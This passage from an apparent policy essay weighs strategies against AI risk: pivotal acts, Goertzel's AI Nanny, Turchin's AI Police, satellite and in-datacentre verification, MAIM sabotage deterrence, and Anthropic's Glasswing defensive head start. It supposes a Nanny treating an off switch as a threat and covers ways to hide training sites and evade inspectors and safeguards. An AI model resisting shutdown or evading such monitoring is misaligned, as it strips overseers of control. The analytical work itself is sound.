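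This is a problem for the stable period in MIRI's 2017 plan, because a limited AI might end the danger from other projects without giving its owners the patience or unity to use the time well. The scenario shows only that removing competitors doesn't remove internal pressure, not that the pressure will be severe. Before the act, a project could prepare by working on later problems and settling who will make the decisions afterwards.

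### MIRI's change of strategy

MIRI no longer puts its main effort into making the 2017 plan possible. By the end of 2020, it had concluded that the research programme it began in 2017 had largely failed. In 2023 it turned mainly to policy and public communication, because it thought alignment research was very unlikely to succeed in time, and because the release of ChatGPT had made officials and the public more willing to discuss extinction. Its chief aim is now an international agreement to halt progress towards AI smarter than people.

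Yudkowsky and Soares also came to believe that people shouldn't attempt to align such AI at their current level of intelligence. They would rather people first found ways to enhance human intelligence. A large enough enhancement would itself be a pivotal act by Yudkowsky's definition, but critics doubt that it could arrive before dangerous AI unless a halt comes first.

A halt that many governments agree to and enforce would be a pivotal process in Critch's sense. MIRI came to support such a halt because it lost hope that anyone would align even a minimal AGI in time, not because it became confident in governments. An agreement among governments doesn't depend on having an aligned AGI. Limited AI would then have a smaller role, such as helping governments check that every country has stopped.

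## Worldwide monitoring and enforcement by narrow AI

Because new AI projects keep starting, some proposals would use AI to permanently monitor the world for forbidden AI development and help stop it. The oldest would put a superhuman AI in charge. Later ones leave the decisions to one dominant state, or to many states that agree to let each other check for violations.

### Goertzel's AI Nanny

*Does Humanity Need an AI Nanny?* (Goertzel, 2011) suggests building an AI somewhat more intelligent than people, perhaps as far above us as we are above apes. It would use surveillance systems everywhere and a huge number of robots to keep the world under control temporarily, while people worked out how to create far more powerful AI safely.

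The Nanny's restrictions are in its goals. It would have strong inhibitions against changing those goals, against rapidly increasing its own intelligence, and against doing anything that a strong majority of people would oppose if they knew about it beforehand. It would have to hand over control to a more intelligent AI within 200 years, a number that Goertzel admits is arbitrary. Until then, it would block any technology that threatened its work and help abolish disease, involuntary death and scarcity.

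Goertzel argues from five premises. The first is that halting technological progress is impractical. The second and third are that this progress lets small groups do more and more damage, and that people are becoming less able to monitor it. The fourth is that a Nanny is much easier to build than an AI that could reliably bring about a good future by improving itself. The fifth is that permanent limits on new technology are undesirable, which is why the Nanny must be temporary.

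The weakest of these claims today is that a Nanny is easier to build. Goertzel imagined a system whose programmers write its goals explicitly. He conceded that building one might be harder if its designers only weakly understood how it worked, which fairly describes modern AI. Developers have no reliable way to give such a system the inhibitions that are supposed to make the Nanny safe.

Goertzel also conceded that the Nanny might misread its instructions. He proposed also instructing it to stay open-minded about that possibility, but accepted that it might misread this instruction too. An AI that must block any technology threatening its work could also easily treat an off switch as such a threat. Goertzel called the system powerful yet limited, but its enormous autonomy and access make it closer to a sovereign AI with a fixed term.

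### Turchin's AI police

Alexey Turchin, who helped draw the distinction between local and global solutions, proposed worldwide policing without a superhuman AI. In his plan, people direct a narrow AI whose power comes from huge quantities of data and the resources of the state that owns it.

First, a state gains a decisive strategic advantage. Turchin thinks this is most likely to happen in the intelligence agency of a nuclear superpower, because it already has the data, money and secrecy. The state then uses its advantage to take control of the world and sets up a surveillance system, which he calls AI Police, to identify the researchers and companies doing forbidden work. After that, it either bans advanced AI or develops it slowly along some safe path.

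The state also has to know that it is ahead. Turchin gives the example of the machine that helped the Allies break Germany's Enigma code. The codebreakers could infer that Germany had no similar machine, because otherwise it would have switched to harder codes. A state that only guesses that it is ahead could start a war it can't win. Turchin expects even a real lead to last no more than about a year.

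He describes this as what a coldly rational state might do, but he doesn't recommend it. Without an overwhelming advantage, he warns, the plan means starting a war against the whole world. If it succeeded, it might produce a totalitarian world government, or a corrupt one captured by private interests. The state would probably act for nationalistic reasons and go on neglecting AI safety. He would much prefer countries to set up a committee against global risks through the United Nations, though he thinks even that committee would need AI to watch for dangerous research.

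The plan amounts to a unilateral pivotal act followed by permanent policing. But a gentler scheme would still depend on most of the same assumptions: dangerous projects leave traces, narrow AI can detect them, somebody can act on what it finds, and the enforcer stays restrained afterwards.

### Traces of a hidden project

Training a leading AI model takes thousands of specialised chips, which use a great deal of electricity and give off a great deal of heat. Koopmanschap and Barten (2026), in *How to Catch a GPU*, examine how visible a site would be at different sizes, using Nvidia's H100 chip as the unit:

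| Size of site | Power | What an observer would see |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 H100s | about 10 MW | Cooling towers or large chillers, unusual on such a small building |
| 1,000 H100s | about 1 MW | Air-cooled chillers like those on a hospital or supermarket |
| 100 H100s | about 0.1 MW | A 12-metre container with ordinary air conditioning |

In an experiment with satellite pictures, a program trained to recognise data centres found every one above 10 MW in its test sample but missed all four of the smaller ones. Because the sample included so few small sites, 10 MW is only an approximate limit for detection.

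Those estimates assume that nobody is hiding anything. A determined government could build underground, or inside a factory that already uses a lot of power. Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that inspectors couldn't rule out hidden sites of 10,000 to 100,000 H100s, although hiding one at the top of that range would be difficult. Sales records help limit how many chips could be hidden. Researchers have traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million leading AI chips to the companies that own them, and could probably trace most of the others with more work. That might leave around a million unaccounted for, enough to fill a hundred sites of 10,000 if each chip is about as powerful as an H100.

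Teague, Rajmohan and Muehlhaeuser (2026) think someone cheating on an AI treaty would be more likely to hide a data center on land, either underground or in disguise, than underwater. Their paper, *Could Underwater Data Centers Pose a Risk to AI Treaty Verification?*, considers a training run on 100,000 H100s at the bottom of the sea. Power and cooling would be manageable, and heat sensors would probably miss the site in all but shallow, calm water. But maintenance would be difficult. When Meta trained one of its models on 16,384 chips, unexpected interruptions came about every three hours, and engineers often fix faults of this kind by unplugging and cleaning parts by hand. Construction would also require pressure vessels and cable-laying ships, and the world has only about 60 such ships.

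New chips are easier to track than old ones because so few companies can produce them. TSMC in Taiwan makes almost all of the most advanced processors, and ASML in the Netherlands makes the machines that print the finest circuits. Inspectors could track each new chip from the factory to a monitored site, so they would mainly have to search for chips hidden before the tracking began.

The claim about traces is true of the largest projects in 2026. It becomes less true as better methods let developers build the same system with fewer chips or spread the training over several small sites. Fast progress in AI software would therefore make monitoring weaker when monitoring is most needed.

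### Picking out the traces

A program that recognises cooling towers is a very limited AI system, and it would be of little use to anyone who stole it. Its main weakness is false alarms, which increase with the number of innocent buildings it has to check. Suppose there are 30,000 data centres, three of which house illegal projects, and the program catches all three but wrongly flags 1% of the rest. Inspectors would have about 300 false alarms to check, which is a lot of work but possible. If the illegal projects were small enough to hide among a million ordinary businesses, the same error rate would produce 10,000 false alarms, many of them in countries that don't welcome inspectors.

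Monitors have to watch people more when the hardware leaves fewer traces. Turchin's AI Police would watch people from the start, identifying everyone capable of forbidden research and looking for early signs of it, as some police departments have tried to predict crime. Such a system has to read messages and guess at intentions. It needs broader abilities than a system that recognises buildings, and it is far easier to abuse.

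The people running a secret project would also try to fool the program. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2025) says that AI-assisted checks will be viable only if developers can make the AI competent, trustworthy and robust against such opponents. A program that works well on data centres whose owners want publicity has not yet been tested against people trying to deceive it.

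### Acting on a finding

Koopmanschap and Barten leave open what should happen after detection. A government can send the police within its own country, and other countries might use trade sanctions against a small country. Enforcement is harder against the United States or China, which lead the world in AI and have nuclear weapons.

*Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* argues that either country is unlikely to go to war over a rival's project that looks harmless, and that cyberattacks probably wouldn't be enough to eliminate one. But it suggests that either might risk nuclear war if the rival seemed about to gain a decisive advantage, as the United States did in the Cuban missile crisis. Governments may therefore fail to act on early evidence and overreact if the evidence comes late. A better detection program would help by giving them more time to respond, but it wouldn't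 ensure that they used that time.

### Restraining the enforcer

A system able to find every secret AI project could also find a journalist's source or an opposition party's plans. Whoever controlled it would have unusual power over everybody else, and some reason to exaggerate the danger that justified the system.

Goertzel compares the Nanny to government, which he dislikes but prefers to rule by armed gangs. The comparison is only partly reasonable. People put up with governments partly because courts, elections and rival states hold them in check, but a worldwide enforcer would have no rivals. The scheme works by ensuring that nobody else is strong enough to enforce a 200-year limit on the Nanny's power, so the limit means little.

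The argument that people can recover from oppression but not from extinction is a strong reply to complaints about temporary surveillance. It is weaker against a regime that uses surveillance to detect every attempt to remove it, and Bostrom counts a permanent global tyranny as an existential catastrophe. Turchin also points out that a world government that refused to use more advanced AI might fail to foresee new dangers, while one that used it would face the control problem again.

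For now, a single state thus seems able to do the detection that policing requires. The main risks of such policing are war and tyranny. Better narrow AI would not reduce either risk, and it could make tyranny worse.

### Checking by consent

States could instead agree on limits and let each other check compliance. This approach, called verification, avoids the need for a dominant enforcer. But an AI company's models and code are among its most valuable secrets, so governments are unlikely to let a rival state's inspectors read them.

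Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, divide the job in two. Inspectors have to confirm that the declared uses of large groups of chips are what the owner says they are, and that there are no undeclared uses. The report describes six largely independent ways to gather evidence:

- security features inside the chips
- devices that intercept the data passing between chips
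- sensors that measure, for example, how much power the chips use
- programmes for whistleblowers
- interviews with staff
- ordinary intelligence work

If each of the six methods independently missed half of all violations, only one violation in 64 would escape all of them. In practice, the methods may miss the same violations. For instance, a device attached to a declared data centre detects nothing at an undeclared one.

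*Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) proposes a way to check a data centre's declared work without exposing it. The inspectors' equipment records all traffic into and out of the data centre, but only as hashes, which are short codes calculated from the data. The same data always give the same hash, but it is impractical to work out the data from the hash. If the inspectors later question a particular period, the owner has to show that the declared work matches the hashes recorded then. A company that had secretly trained a forbidden model would have traffic it couldn't explain. The method doesn't try to find undeclared data centres.

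Limited AI could also inspect a company's secret code. Scher and Thiergart list "zero-knowledge code review" among the checks that AI might make possible. An AI system would examine the code and tell the inspectors only whether it complied with the agreement. The two sides could then erase the AI's memory of any valuable ideas it had seen, which they couldn't do with a human inspector. Both sides would have to trust the AI, though. Each would worry that the other had trained it to overlook something or leak information, and a clever programmer might write code that deceived it.

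AI might also help with the negotiations. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025), in *Against racing to AGI*, cite evidence that language models can improve political deliberation. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, which they wrote with Matthew Rendall, adds that more advanced AI could reduce misunderstandings between states and perhaps let them make binding commitments. These are modest grounds for hope, because helping citizens find common ground is very different from settling a dispute between rival powers, neither of which is likely to accept the other's AI as a neutral mediator. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum also stress that many social processes, including democratic legislation, can't be sped up at will.

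Verification also needs limits. Baker and colleagues warn that it could leak secrets, hold back innovation and concentrate power. They would confine it to projects that use thousands of chips for months, which would exempt small companies and ordinary users. If a tool can also be used to punish, for example by switching off chips, they suggest requiring several parties to approve its use. This is a better safeguard than one enforcer's promise to behave well, because no single government could remove it.

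### What exists in 2026

Outsiders already monitor the biggest AI data centres. By August 2026, Epoch AI's public directory, *AI Data Centers*, covered 75 of them in North America, Europe and Asia, with satellite pictures and estimates of their computing power. The Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* describes satellite pictures as a useful independent check on other lists, which vary in accuracy. But Epoch AI acknowledges in 404 Media's *Researchers Are Hunting America for Hidden Datacenters* that the directory misses obscure sites, and that the many data centres below 100 MW could add up to a significant share of AI computing. Its estimates of cooling capacity can also be wrong by a factor of two.

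Checks inside data centres are much less mature. Some security features are already common in chips, and Baker and colleagues think whistleblower programmes and interviews could start with little preparation. They expect that cheats could evade the chip-based checks until much more research is done. Many of the devices don't exist yet, and nobody has tested them against a state determined to evade them.

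Efforts to control biological weapons show how politically difficult worldwide AI enforcement could be. President Trump told the United Nations in September 2025 that the United States would lead an effort to enforce the Biological Weapons Convention, the treaty banning such weapons, with an AI verification system. Fluegel (2025), writing for the Carnegie Endowment, called the declaration unexpected. The convention has no verification regime for AI to improve. Georgetown Security Studies Review's *How Would an AI Verification System Work in the Biological Weapons Convention?* notes that software can't create one without the members' agreement, but suggests it could build trust by helping them collect and compare information. Lewis (2026), in *Negotiating AI Limits and Biological Weapons*, dismisses calls for an international agreement on AI and biological weapons as "disconnected from reality".

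### Mutual assured AI malfunction

Verification can expose a violation without stopping it. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) relies on sabotage to stop violations. It argues that if one state makes an aggressive bid to dominate the world through AI, its rivals will disable the project before it succeeds, and that no state will try if they all expect this. The paper calls this arrangement mutual assured AI malfunction (MAIM), after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction.

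MAIM only partly resembles nuclear deterrence. A nuclear power threatens to retaliate after an attack, whereas under MAIM a state strikes first, at a project it considers an imminent threat. The state would begin with covert sabotage, move on to open cyberattacks, and bomb data centres only as a last resort. The clearest trigger is an "intelligence recursion", Hendrycks and colleagues' term for AI systems doing AI research entirely by themselves.

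Critics doubt that states could tell when a rival had reached that point. AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025) argues that watching a rival's progress is harder than the scheme assumes. METR's work at Anthropic supports this, since its estimate of the company's acceleration had a wide margin of error even with inside access, and a foreign spy would usually see less than METR did.

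MIRI's *Refining MAIM*, by David Abecassis, raises the problem that rivals would have no time to respond if a recursion took only days or weeks. Hendrycks and Khoja (2025), in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, answer that most projections have a recursion taking months or years, and that states could agree on earlier triggers if necessary. They also argue that deterrence doesn't need exact triggers. The United States has never said precisely which cyberattack on its power grid would bring a nuclear response, and no rival has tested that threshold.

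A further objection, from Iskander Rehman and colleagues at the research organisation RAND, is that sabotage may not cost enough to deter anyone. A state that gives up its project loses the project, and a state that continues and suffers sabotage loses much the same thing, so it might as well try. Let *V* be the value the state places on success, *q* the chance that sabotage stops it, and *C* any further cost that the saboteurs impose. Continuing is worse than giving up only if

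*q* × *C* > (1 − *q*) × *V*

If *C* is zero, the threat deters nobody unless sabotage is certain to work. If sabotage works 90% of the time, *C* must exceed a ninth of *V*. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that the state would also have to spend heavily on protecting its project, which would slow the project down, and that its defiance would justify stronger measures. Both effects would raise *C*. Fear of losing control of the AI would also strengthen deterrence by lowering *V*, but only for governments that take that danger seriously.

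MAIM conflicts with another protective use of AI, cyberdefence. It depends on data centres staying vulnerable, and its supporters ask states not to harden them too much. But Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum point out that a large AI project could use its own AI systems to find and fix security holes until even a powerful state couldn't break in. If that reduced *q* from 90% to 50%, the same formula would require *C* to exceed *V* itself, nine times as much as before. Once covert sabotage stopped working, only the threat of missiles would remain. A mistake about what was happening in a data centre could then start a nuclear war.

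The best defences against theft and misuse may undermine MAIM as a side effect. A company can't easily avoid this by keeping its defences weak, since weak defences also let criminals and hostile states steal its models.

Even a successful deterrent would only gain time. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum expect better methods and chips to keep reducing the need for big data centres, which are the easiest targets. They also worry that a long standoff would encourage each side to train AI that strongly favours its own country and works against the other. Such training could make the AI more inclined to seek power.

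Hendrycks and Khoja answer that much of this danger comes from the race to build superintelligence, which would tempt states to sabotage each other even without MAIM. They argue that agreed warnings and inspections would make that temptation less dangerous. This is a good argument for discussing the danger and for inspections, but a weaker one for relying on sabotage, because the parts of MAIM that do most to reduce tension require states to cooperate.

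### Agreements by December 2026

Cooperation between the United States and China had only begun. After a summit in September 2026, the United States announced a dialogue on AI and a channel for AI incidents, according to Axios' *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions*. Presidents Trump and Xi discussed AI again in Shenzhen in November. Trump said they agreed that some joint guardrails were necessary but gave no details, as Catherine Thorbecke reports in *The AI arms race has a new front*. An incident channel might keep a misunderstanding from escalating, but it doesn't let either country check what the other is building.

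By 4 December, members of the US Congress had made three major proposals to regulate the most advanced AI, but none had become law. Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* explains that each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models. The most relevant to verification is the SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft that would place government evaluators inside AI companies. These evaluators could give other countries some evidence that American companies were keeping an agreement. But most of the draft's measures would take 18 months to start, so even if Congress had passed it that week, they would have begun only in mid-2028, later than the AI Futures Project's forecast for a superhuman AI researcher.

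## Giving defenders a head start against misuse

Dangerous AI abilities may spread before governments agree on how to limit them. Defenders can still prepare if they get to use those abilities first. For example, if a software company can find security flaws in its products six months before criminals can, it has that time to fix them, and it can do so without a treaty or power over anyone else.

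### Changing the order of inventions

In 2002, Bostrom proposed "differential technological development", which means slowing down dangerous technologies and speeding up beneficial ones, especially those that protect against the dangers. People who doubt that anyone can stop a technology may still accept this, because changing the order in which two inventions arrive may be easier than preventing one of them. A vaccine that is ready before an epidemic saves far more lives than the same vaccine would a year later.

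Vitalik Buterin, a cofounder of the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, proposed a version called d/acc in his 2023 essay *My techno-optimism*. The "acc" is short for acceleration, and the "d" can stand for defence, decentralisation, democracy or differential. Buterin wants people to speed up technologies that favour defenders over attackers, such as secure software and cleaner indoor air, as long as these don't put one government or company in charge of everyone else. That condition rules out schemes like Turchin's AI Police.

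Forethought's *AI Tools for Existential Security* (2025) applies the idea to AI itself. General progress will eventually make most useful AI tools possible, but people can bring some of them forward by collecting the right training data, writing tests that measure performance, setting aside computing power, or preparing institutions to adopt a tool as soon as it works. This might gain only weeks or months for tools that companies already want to sell, but years for neglected ones. Even a small gain could matter a great deal if it brings a protective ability into use before the matching harmful one. Forethought also notes that one group can often speed up a helpful tool by itself, whereas delaying a harmful one more often takes broad agreement.

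Software security doesn't fit this scheme neatly, because attackers and defenders need the same bug-finding ability. The developer can only decide who uses it first. The head start is the time between one developer reaching a capability and others having it too. The developer doesn't fully control how long that lasts, since a competitor can catch up or somebody can steal the model. It also ends if the developer decides to sell the model to everyone.

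### Why leaders get there first

In a 2023 paper, Lennart Heim, Konstantin Pilz and Nicholas Brown explained why to expect such a head start. Better chips and algorithms keep lowering the cost of training an AI system to any given level, so small developers can afford what only large ones could before. But large developers use the same improvements to go further. The biggest spenders therefore tend to discover new abilities first, including dangerous ones, and everyone else follows as the price falls.

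Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues (2024), in *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI*, give an example of how quickly it can fall. Training GPT-3 took at least $4.6 million of computing in 2020. Two years later, a company called Mosaic claimed to offer the same performance for a tenth of the cost. Suppose that the cost of a given ability falls by a factor of *g* each year and that a follower has 1/*k* of the leader's budget. The follower then arrives

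*T* = ln *k* / ln *g*

years after the leader. At Mosaic's rate, *g* is about 3.2, so a developer with a tenth of the leader's budget is two years behind and one with a hundredth is four years behind. If costs fell tenfold every year, both delays would halve.

Real followers can be quicker, because many of them never have to train a model. Some companies publish their models' weights, the numbers that training produces, so anyone can download and run them. In *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, Britain's AI Security Institute found that two recent open-weight models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, performed about as well at hacking as leading closed models released four to seven months earlier. For open-weight models from the first nine months of 2025, the gap had been six to ten months.

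The lower figure comes from 70 short tasks, and the higher one from simulated company networks that lack the defenses and alarms of a well-protected real network. AISI considers the network results weaker evidence because it has fewer of them. Its tests also show that little protection remains once a model's weights are public. DeepSeek's model occasionally refused a task, and the testers simply asked again. Nobody can withdraw a model released this way or see what people do with it.

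A lead of a few months can mean a large difference in ability. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* estimated in February 2026 that the length of hacking tasks AI can complete was doubling every 4.7 months. At that pace, an AI system four months behind the leader can complete tasks a little over half as long as the leader can, and one seven months behind can complete tasks about a third as long.

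### The condition for success

A flaw in a program stops being useful to attackers only when users are running a corrected version. Somebody has to find the flaw, check that it is real, write a correction (a patch), and get people to install it. The head start is long enough for that flaw if

finding + checking + fixing + installing < head start

Suppose defenders need a day to find a flaw, a month to check it, two months to fix it and four months to install the fix. With a six-month head start, they would finish about a month late. A model that found the flaw instantly would save them a day.

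Volume matters as well as speed. If an AI finds 10,000 possible flaws and people can check 500 a month, the last one won't be checked for 20 months, even if each check takes only an hour. A model that finds more flaws lengthens the wait unless it also does some of the checking.

The condition is strict because an attacker may need only one unfixed flaw. If defenders have fixed a share *f* of the flaws in a system, and an attacker finds *m* of the original flaws at random, the chance that all *m* are already fixed is *f*^*m*. For an attacker who finds ten flaws, that chance is about 35% if defenders have fixed 90% of the flaws, and about 90% if they have fixed 99%.

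AI tools don't seem to search at random, though. The team behind OpenSSH, a program for logging in to remote computers, has seen other researchers independently find several security bugs that AI tools had already found. The team now plans to release fixes more often instead of saving them up, according to Hackaday's *This Week In Security* (2026). If attackers' tools tend to find the same flaws as defenders' tools, repairs do more good than the formula implies. But the flaws that defenders have found and not yet repaired are then among those attackers are most likely to find.

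Defenders can also take measures that don't depend on finding each flaw. Bernardi and colleagues distinguish measures that make an attack harder to attempt from those that make it less likely to succeed and those that limit the damage afterwards. A hospital might require a second proof of identity at login, give few employees access to patient records, and keep backups that an intruder can't reach. These steps don't require advanced AI, and with them in place attackers need more than a single unpatched program.

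### Project Glasswing

The largest attempt to use a head start this way began on 7 April 2026. Anthropic had trained a general-purpose model, Claude Mythos Preview, which it thought could outdo all but the most skilled people at finding and exploiting software flaws. It kept the model from the public and gave access to it to organisations that maintain important software. Anthropic's launch statement, *Project Glasswing* (2026), names eleven partners, including Apple, Google, Microsoft and the Linux Foundation, and mentions more than 40 other organisations. About 150 more were to join in June.

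One early find was a 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, that let an attacker crash any machine running it just by connecting to it. Another was in a line of code in video software that automated tests had run five million times without detecting the problem.

Anthropic also used the model on more than 1,000 open-source projects, whose code anyone can read and reuse. Much of the internet relies on such projects, and volunteers maintain many of them. By 22 May, Anthropic had the following results:

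- Mythos Preview had flagged 23,019 possible flaws, and rated 6,202 of them high or critical in severity.
- People, mostly at six outside security firms, had checked 1,752 of those 6,202. They found that 1,587 were real (91%) and that 1,094 deserved a high or critical rating (62%).
- Anthropic had told maintainers about 530 serious flaws.
- Maintainers had patched 75 of those.

If the unchecked flaws were like the checked ones, nearly 3,900 of the 6,202 would be serious. On that estimate, maintainers had fixed about 2% of the serious flaws the model had found.

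Anthropic gave three reasons for the low number of patches. Many maintainers were still early in the 90 days that the company's policy normally allows before it publishes a flaw. Some had probably released patches without announcing them. Many were also overloaded. Several told Anthropic they were severely short of capacity, and some asked it to report flaws more slowly. Serious flaws took two weeks to patch on average, but that average excludes flaws that are still unpatched, so the slowest cases are missing from it.

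The first reason is a fair defence of the maintainers, but it also exposes a weakness in the plan. A ninety-day allowance is sensible when outsiders would take years to find the same flaw, but too long if they will have a comparable model in two months.

Companies that repaired their own code did much better. Mozilla found and fixed 271 flaws in one version of Firefox while testing Mythos Preview, more than ten times as many as it had found two versions earlier with an older Claude model. Business customers of another Anthropic tool patched over 2,100 flaws in three weeks using a weaker, publicly available model. Anthropic attributes the difference largely to companies fixing their own code. A company can check a report and change its code the same day, while an outside finder has to write to volunteers and wait for them.

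Having a paid security team rather than a few volunteers therefore seems to matter more than which model is used. Anthropic's launch budget was better suited to finding flaws than to repairing them. Anthropic offered up to $100 million in credits for using the model and $4 million in donations to open-source security organisations. Partners could also spend credits on writing patches, but credits don't pay volunteers to review those patches.

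### Progress since May

Anthropic (2026) keeps a public dashboard of its open-source work. The May totals for all severities survive in a mailing-list message by Coopersmith (2026), in *Anthropic's coordinated vulnerability disclosure dashboard*, so it is possible to compare them with the latest ones:

| All severities | 22 May 2026 | 2 November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Possible flaws found | 23,019 | 37,966 |
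| Flaws reported to maintainers | 1,596 | 5,087 |
| Patches that Anthropic knows of | 97 | 629 |
| Patches as a share of reports | 6% | 12% |

The November count of possible flaws includes flaws found by other Claude models. In the 23 weeks between the two dates, the number of reports grew by about 3,500 and the number of patches by 532, or about 23 a week. At that rate, maintainers would need almost four years to patch the remaining 4,458 reported flaws, even if Anthropic reported no more. The true time is probably shorter, because some reports don't call for a patch and Anthropic misses some patches, but it would have to be much shorter to fit within a head start of a few months.

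Checking is slow too, and outside firms had reviewed only 6,376 of the 37,966 possible flaws by November. Anthropic says this human review limits the pace. In October, it began offering OSS Scanner, a free service that sends AI-written reports straight to projects that ask for them, without human review. When professional testers examined 97 serious findings from an early version, 85 met Anthropic's standard for reporting, 11 were real but already known, and one was wrong, according to Help Net Security's *Anthropic offers free AI security scans to open-source maintainers* (2026). Anton Arapov of the OpenSSL Corporation, whose software encrypts much of the web's traffic, said the reports were as good as those from people and sometimes better.

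Daniel Stenberg, who leads curl, a widely used program for transferring data, had a less positive experience with the scanner, which sent his project 45 supposed vulnerabilities in one email. Stenberg writes in *curl on OSS-Scanner* that the maintainers accepted five as vulnerabilities, all of low severity. Another 36 were ordinary bugs, three were not bugs at all, and one was so wrong that following its advice would have created the weakness it described. Some of the suggested patches were nearly right, but more often people had to work through an overlong report and write the fix themselves.

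These results conflict less than they seem to, because the testers looked only at findings the scanner rated serious, while nearly all of those sent to curl were initially rated low. Curl's maintainers have also examined its code unusually closely for decades. But the service moves the checking to people who were already short of time, so Anthropic aims it at teams that can keep up with the serious reports they already receive. In August it also announced $35 million in credits for helping open-source projects, partly to automate patching, which is closer to the need shown by the May figures.

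### How long the head start lasted

On 9 June, nine weeks after the restricted launch, Anthropic publicly released Claude Fable 5, a model of the same class. Three days later, it shut off access for all customers after the US government ordered it to keep foreign nationals from using the model (Greenberg Traurig, *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, 2026). The government then lifted the order, and access returned from 1 July, according to the Free Press Journal. Even counting to 1 July, defenders had a head start of 85 days, less than the 90 days maintainers normally get to fix a single flaw.

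But public release doesn't immediately give criminals the model's full abilities. Fable 5 came with safeguards that passed some requests to a weaker model (using AI systems to filter requests is itself a protective use). The head start ends more decisively when an open-weight model catches up, because its users can remove the safeguards. If the lag of four to seven months also held for Mythos Preview, an open-weight model would have caught up between August and early November. AISI warns that it can't tell from its measurements whether open models will match Mythos Preview's leap, so the lag may be longer this time.

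Anthropic couldn't have extended the head start much by itself. In April, AISI saw a similar leap in OpenAI's GPT-5.5. Hackaday reports that in October, an unreleased OpenAI model searched the core of the Linux operating system and produced 948 working attacks that give an ordinary user full control of the machine. This cost about $1.2 million. Several companies would have to slow development at once to lengthen the head start.

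Each stronger model also starts a new race before the last one has finished. On 1 December, AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reported that both OpenAI models, with their safeguards off, broke into its hardest simulated network in every completed run. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol had failed every time. AISI had planted a way into its earlier networks but not this one, so the models found routes its designers didn't know about. These models may also find flaws that Mythos Preview missed, so defenders will have to search the same code again.

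So far, this has not led to a surge in recorded attacks. Patrick Garrity, a researcher at the security company VulnCheck, told Open Source Security (2026) that reported flaws had risen sharply in the first half of the year but the number that attackers exploited had not grown. By November, the US government's list of exploited flaws included only about 200 of the roughly 95,000 catalogued in 2026. Most flaws evidently never matter to attackers, so a long queue of unpatched ones is less alarming than it looks. But it would be rash to conclude that the head start worked, because attackers without access to the best models had little chance to use them in the first half of the year, and a list of known attacks leaves out those that nobody noticed.

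### Disputes over the results

The security expert Bruce Schneier was among the first to question Anthropic's account. In *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update* (Schneier, 2026), he welcomed the discovery of the flaws but found it odd that maintainers had patched almost none of them. He objected that Anthropic expected people to trust it without seeing the details, and he denied that Mythos Preview was better than other models at finding flaws.

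Anthropic has a good reason to withhold details, since publishing an unpatched flaw helps attackers. It has partly answered the complaint by publishing a hash of each finding it reports or plans to report. Once the details come out, anyone can check them against the hash, which would expose a finding invented afterwards. Until then, the hash can't show whether a flaw is serious or new.

*Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (Ho, 2026), a review of the public evidence for Epoch AI, partly supports both Schneier and Anthropic. Ho found a real jump in the ability to exploit flaws, about seven months ahead of the earlier trend, but an unclear practical gain in finding them. If that is right, defenders could have done much of the searching with models they already had, and the best reason for restricting Mythos Preview was the harm attackers could do with it. Its skill at exploitation still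 has some defensive value because, as Arapov noted, an engineer can confirm a flaw right away when the report includes a working attack.

In *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In*, Garrity (2026) examined Anthropic's public ledger of findings in September. Of the flaws that both Claude and the maintainers had rated, Claude rated 91.5% as high or critical, while the maintainers gave only 51.3% those ratings. In 18 cases, somebody had patched the flaw before Anthropic reported it. The dashboard showed 421 patched flaws, but the ledger showed 202.

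By November, the two sources were further apart, at 629 and 217. Infosecurity Magazine's *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (2026) reports that Garrity also found 1,654 duplicates and 419 withdrawn entries in the ledger. He asked how this fitted with Anthropic's claim that 94.2% of the findings its partners reviewed were real. Anthropic's *About this dashboard* (2026) partly explains the gap, since the percentage includes duplicates and bugs that maintainers don't intend to fix. It therefore measures how often the model correctly identifies a problem in the code, rather than how often its findings give maintainers information they need, and that second rate determines how much of their time the project uses well.

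The main result holds even with the higher count of patches. Seven months after the launch, maintainers had patched about one in eight of the open-source flaws reported to them. Glasswing did not meet the condition for those projects within any plausible estimate of the head start. It came much closer for companies like Mozilla that could fix their own code.

### From patch to installation

A patch protects only the people who install it, and none of the dashboard's figures measure installation. In October, developers of the Linux kernel, the core of the system that runs most of the world's servers, changed four lines to fix a flaw that could let a stranger take over some machines through the internet. An Anthropic researcher had reported the flaw, and Claude had written a working attack to show that it could be exploited. Hackaday reported in early November that, about two weeks after the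 fix, Ubuntu and Red Hat, two of the best-known versions of Linux, had still not passed it on to their users. One researcher counted about 2.1 million servers that accepted the type of connection involved, and somebody was already scanning the internet for them. Administrators who knew about the flaw could protect their servers in the meantime by switching off the affected feature.

AI makes this delay more dangerous because attackers can use it to find the flaw from the patch and quickly build an attack. The Atlantic Council's *New AI models are pushing open-source security to its limits* cites an Anthropic test in which Mythos Preview turned recently disclosed flaws in Firefox and Windows into working attacks within hours, for roughly $2,000 each. Releasing a patch can therefore leave users who install it late worse off than before. Their head start is the time between the patch's release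 and the first attack built from it, which may be only a day.

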